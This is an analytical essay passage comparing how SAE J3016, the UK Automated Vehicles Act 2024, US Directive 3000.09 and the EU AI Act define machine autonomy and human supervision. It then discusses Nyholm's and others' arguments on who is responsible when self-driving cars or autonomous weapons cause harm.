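| 0 | At most warns the driver or helps for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
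| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks or the car plainly fails |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and gets to safety by itself if it cannot continue | Need do nothing |
| 5 | The same, wherever a typical driver could manage | Need do nothing |

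At Level 3, a user no longer has to supervise the car but must still respond to its prompts. SAE International calls this remaining dependence "receptivity", and compares it to noticing a fire alarm without having monitored it. Only from Level 4 does the car need neither monitoring nor intervention. Even then, a remote worker may advise a car that gets stuck, because by SAE's definition the car is still doing all the driving.

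Users decide where and when to go, and SAE excludes these "strategic" decisions from the driving task. A taxi fleet's software may choose destinations, but for purposes that a dispatcher or company has defined.

Manufacturers assign an SAE level according to how they intend a feature to work, and SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. A car designed for Level 4 therefore remains at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises the whole trip. The level indicates what the manufacturer expects of the person in the car, so a high level does not imply that the car drives well. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks reached Level 4 decades ago, which SAE considers easier than building a Level 3 car for open roads in bad weather.

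SAE deliberately avoids the word "autonomous", for three main reasons:

- Robotics researchers used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently. Other people then stretched it to mean "automated", which hides whether a car relies on outside help. SAE would call a car that does so "cooperative".
- Some people apply the word only to Level 5, others to every level, and some American state laws to Level 3 and above.
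- In law, autonomy means self-government, and even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users.

The third reason is close to the philosophers' objection, though it comes from an engineering body. It is better supported by the systems' obedience to users than by their reliance on algorithms, since people's behaviour has causes too.

### Great Britain's self-driving test

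Of the five definitions, only the one in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* rules out human monitoring. Under the act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its own equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. A passenger can still choose the destination, because control here refers to the vehicle's motion.

The word "immediate" allows for people who monitor the vehicle from further away. The act lets the government license operators of driverless vehicles, who would be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. An employee who notices a stranded taxi and sends a tow truck is clearly not about to intervene in the driving. It is less clear how the word applies to an employee who watches live video from the taxi with a finger on a brake button.

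A car that drives itself for only part of a journey may signal the person in the driving seat to take over. The government must aim to ensure that the person has enough time to do so, that the car drives safely in the meantime, and that it stays safe if nobody responds. SAE expects less of a Level 3 car, which can depend on the person to bring it to safety.

To pass the act's self-driving test, a vehicle must also be able to travel autonomously to an "acceptably safe" standard and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The test applies to particular places and circumstances, so a car might pass only for motorways in daylight. To help them judge safety, ministers must use a statement of principles whose aims must be vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and safer roads overall.

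The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, proposes that automated vehicles need only match careful and competent drivers. Some people had told the department that this was unambitious for machines this capable. It replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, that draft international rules use the proposed standard, and that requiring more would delay the safety benefits. It also argued that careful and competent drivers are better than average, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

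As evidence about current vehicles, the department cites Waymo's finding that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The result is impressive, but it covers one company in the United States and doesn't compare its cars with the better-than-average drivers in the proposed standard. The department intends to look for careful and competent behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. An examiner could observe many of these in an afternoon, but would probably still pass a van that leaves the road once in a thousand hours.

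Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) notes that the government saw no need for a separate principle about driving without human monitoring because the act's definition already covers it. No minister can authorise a vehicle under the act until the principles take effect. The Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework.

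### Weapons that select their own targets

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, was issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which can begin an attack without an operator's approval but allow an operator to monitor them and stop the attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

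A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. This category includes some "fire and forget" missiles, which need no guidance from the operator after launch. The operator of a supervised gun can halt it in the middle of an attack, yet the directive classes the gun as autonomous and the missile as only semi-autonomous. The supervision criterion would reverse this ranking if applied after the missile's launch.

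Under the directive's definition, a weapon's autonomy depends on who picks the target. Of the five definitions, this is the only one under which a human-set task can count against a machine's autonomy, and only if people make the task as narrow as "hit this ship". A weapon is still autonomous if a commander sets the mission and leaves it to find the targets. In the terms used for the concourse robot, the weapon chooses subgoals but not its final goal.

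A weapon can meet the definition even if it selects the wrong targets, but the rest of the directive sets performance requirements. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tests must show that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it stays within the time and area its commanders intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the engagement or request operator input. The US government has explained that the appropriate level of judgement varies between weapons and situations, and that it need not involve manual control. It can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

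### "Varying levels of autonomy" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system partly by its autonomy. Such a system is designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. An explanatory passage in the act describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention.

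This is a very low bar. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission explained that the wording excludes only systems designed to work solely with full manual involvement. A program that needs a person to type in every input still has some independence if it generates the output by itself. A doctor might enter a patient's symptoms, read the program's suggested diagnosis and reject it, all without making the program any less autonomous for the purposes of the act. (It would also have to infer in the required way to count as AI.)

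The system may pursue explicit or implicit objectives. According to the guidelines, explicit objectives include goals that a developer encodes directly. The act's definition sets no standard for outcomes, although its separate rules for high-risk systems cover accuracy and robustness. Those rules also require designers to make effective human oversight possible during use. European law can therefore count a system as autonomous and still require a person to supervise it.

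| Definition | Is monitoring compatible with autonomy? | Is intervention? | Are human-set tasks? | Does it set an outcome standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 8373 | Yes | No | Yes | No, though decision quality affects the degree |
| SAE J3016, which avoids the word | Needed at Levels 1 and 2, unnecessary from Level 3 | May be needed at Level 3, unnecessary from Level 4 | Yes | No |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Not if the person is watching in order to intervene immediately | Not if a person controls the vehicle's motion | Yes | Yes, acceptable safety and legality |
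| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Yes, to stop an attack, but the weapon must be able to proceed without it | Yes, unless a person selects the specific targets | Not in the definition |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, short of fully manual operation | Yes | Not in the definition |

### Can a machine be autonomous while a person watches it?

*UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Wayve and Uber launched a "supervised autonomous" taxi service in London in September 2026. If the supervisor watches the road ready to take over, the phrase is contradictory under the British definition of autonomous travel, but consistent with the American directive's use of the word "autonomous".

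Taken literally, the British wording would have an odd result if it applied to floor scrubbers. Suppose a guard watching the concourse robot with his hand near the stop button leaves for five minutes. The robot would become autonomous when he left and stop being autonomous when he came back, although nothing about the robot had changed.

The self-driving test avoids this because it concerns what a vehicle is *capable* of. According to *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), the official explanatory notes, a vehicle is not capable of travelling autonomously if keeping it safe or legal requires someone to monitor it, ready to intervene. A car that is monitored unnecessarily may not be "travelling autonomously" on that trip, but it can still pass the test. The American definition also concerns an ability, since it covers weapons that *can* select and engage targets without further intervention.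 Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from comparing what a vehicle is doing with what a weapon can do.

The directive and the British test still differ on machines that need human supervision. A weapon that picks targets by itself is autonomous under the directive even if it mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle once in every fifty attacks and a human supervisor has to catch the mistakes. A car that needed a person to catch its mistakes that often would fail the British test.

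The difference makes sense given what each definition is for. In Great Britain, authorisation lets a person stop paying attention to the road, so calling a car autonomous too readily could kill someone. The American label marks weapons that may need extra scrutiny, so the risk is in applying it too rarely. If human supervision were enough to make a weapon non-autonomous, a contractor could avoid the label by adding a supervisor without changing the weapon. The directive does account for supervision by exempting certain supervised weapons that defend ships and bases from its senior-level review, but it still classifies them as autonomous.

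The British notes give the better test of whether a machine can work alone. Under them, as under the supervision criterion, a machine can be autonomous while a person watches it, as long as its work would remain acceptable without that person. The directive's definition concerns a particular decision that the machine makes without human approval. It is useful to know whether a machine makes that decision alone, even if it does so badly.

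### Does responsibility move to the machine?

When a car drives itself without human supervision, British law moves responsibility for its driving from one person to another. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a "user-in-charge", who sits in a position to drive while the car drives itself, generally commits no offence through the way it drives. This protection can end if the car properly asks the user to take over and the allotted time runs out. An "authorised self-driving entity" is legally responsible for how the vehicle drives. The entity must be of good repute and good financial standing, which in practice points to a company rather than the car.

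The philosopher Sven Nyholm gives a moral argument for a similar view in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017). The paper begins with two crashes from 2016 that Google and Tesla did not blame on their cars. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus, Google accepted some of the responsibility. When a Tesla on "autopilot" hit a lorry and the man in the car died, Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible".

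Nyholm accepts that such cars are fairly sophisticated agents. They pursue goals in response to their surroundings, follow rules, and defer to people who can stop them or take over. But they are not *responsible* agents because, like small children, they cannot understand criticism of their actions or defend those actions with reasons.

Nyholm then compares two things a child might do while her father watches. If she decides to play with her toys, she is acting on her own. If her father tells her to rake the leaves and watches to make sure she does it properly, they are acting together, however much of the raking she does. The two cases differ in who started the activity and whose goal it serves. A self-driving car's passenger chooses the destination, designers and lawmakers set its safety goals, and people can stop or update it. He concludes that the car is a junior partner in a collaboration.

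The senior partner in such a partnership is responsible for what it does. If an adult gets a child to help rob a bank, we blame the adult, even if the child holds the gun and does most of the work. Similarly, a military robot serves its commanders' goals, so they remain responsible even when the robot does the shooting. To decide which people are responsible, Nyholm suggests asking who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who understands how it works. He leaves the hardest cases open, such as a private car whose owner chooses the destination while its maker controls how it drives.

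The opposing worry is that a machine may do harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Nyholm describes the philosopher Robert Sparrow's version of this worry, which is about autonomous weapons. The programmers cannot fully predict or control what the weapon will do, and the commander's orders do not fully determine it. The weapon cannot suffer, so punishing it is pointless. Sparrow concludes that it makes no sense to hold any of them responsible.

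Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that crashes of self-driving cars would be so rare that nobody could reasonably expect users to stay alert enough to prevent them, and that users whose cars do crash are merely unlucky. They propose that all users share the cost of crashes through compulsory insurance or a tax. But compensation may not satisfy people who want someone punished. John Danaher calls the lack of a suitable person to punish a "retribution gap".

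Nyholm has a good answer to the point about prediction. If someone knowingly uses a dangerous device that behaves at random, we can hold her responsible for the harm because she chose to use something she could not control. Unpredictability excuses people only if they had no reason to expect it or took reasonable precautions against it.

The raking is a closer comparison than the bank robbery, because the adult wants the robbery to happen and nobody wants the crash. Suppose the girl swings the rake and hits a neighbour. Her father is to blame if he gave her a rake she could not handle, or if he saw her swinging it and did nothing. If he took every sensible precaution, we may think he ought to apologise and pay for the neighbour's glasses, but not that he did anything wrong. Someone who sets another person's task is answerable for a good deal, but not at fault for every accident.

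Three versions of a night at the station show how much of the worry remains. In each, the concourse robot leaves a wet patch without a warning sign, and an early passenger slips on it.

| What people did beforehand | Who is to blame | Who can be made to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The manager knew the robot sometimes forgot the sign and used it anyway | The manager | The railway company |
| The maker found the fault in testing and sold the robot regardless | The maker | The maker |
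| The maker tested carefully, the manager checked the robot, and neither could have foreseen the fault | Nobody | Whoever the law has named in advance |

In the first two rows, the lack of supervision that night does not by itself excuse anyone. In the third, nobody is to blame, but that can happen without robots too, as when a healthy tree falls on a careful person's car. The robot's case differs because a human cleaner who forgot the sign would have been careless. When the station replaces her with a robot, there may be nobody to blame for the same mistake. Nyholm's idea of collaboration doesn't solve this problem, because none of the human partners did anything wrong.

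The British act closes the responsibility gap in practice. If a vehicle does something that would be an offence had a person done it, the vehicle has committed a "traffic infraction", and the authorities can impose civil sanctions on the self-driving entity without finding a careless driver. That gives the company a reason to prevent it from happening again. Some people will still want a culprit, but punishing a person who took proper care would be worse than having no one to blame.

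Supervision can also put responsibility on the wrong person. An operator who has two seconds to stop a weapon but needs five to understand what it is shooting at is only nominally supervising it. The same may be true of a driver expected to stay alert for months in case a car makes a serious mistake. Removing such a supervisor can make it easier to see who should be held responsible, because the people who built and deployed the machine can no longer blame someone who was supposed to be watching.

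Nyholm's argument assumes that people retain authority over the machine, but he counts engineers reviewing its performance and updating its software later as supervision. His argument therefore covers the concourse robot even on a night when nobody watches it. He accepts that there could be a real gap in responsibility if a machine escaped human control so completely that nobody could stop or change it. Even then, the people who released it might be to blame for releasing it. To take over the responsibility itself, the machine would have to be able to understand a criticism and either answer it or change what it does, an ability Nyholm finds missing in today's cars and in small children.
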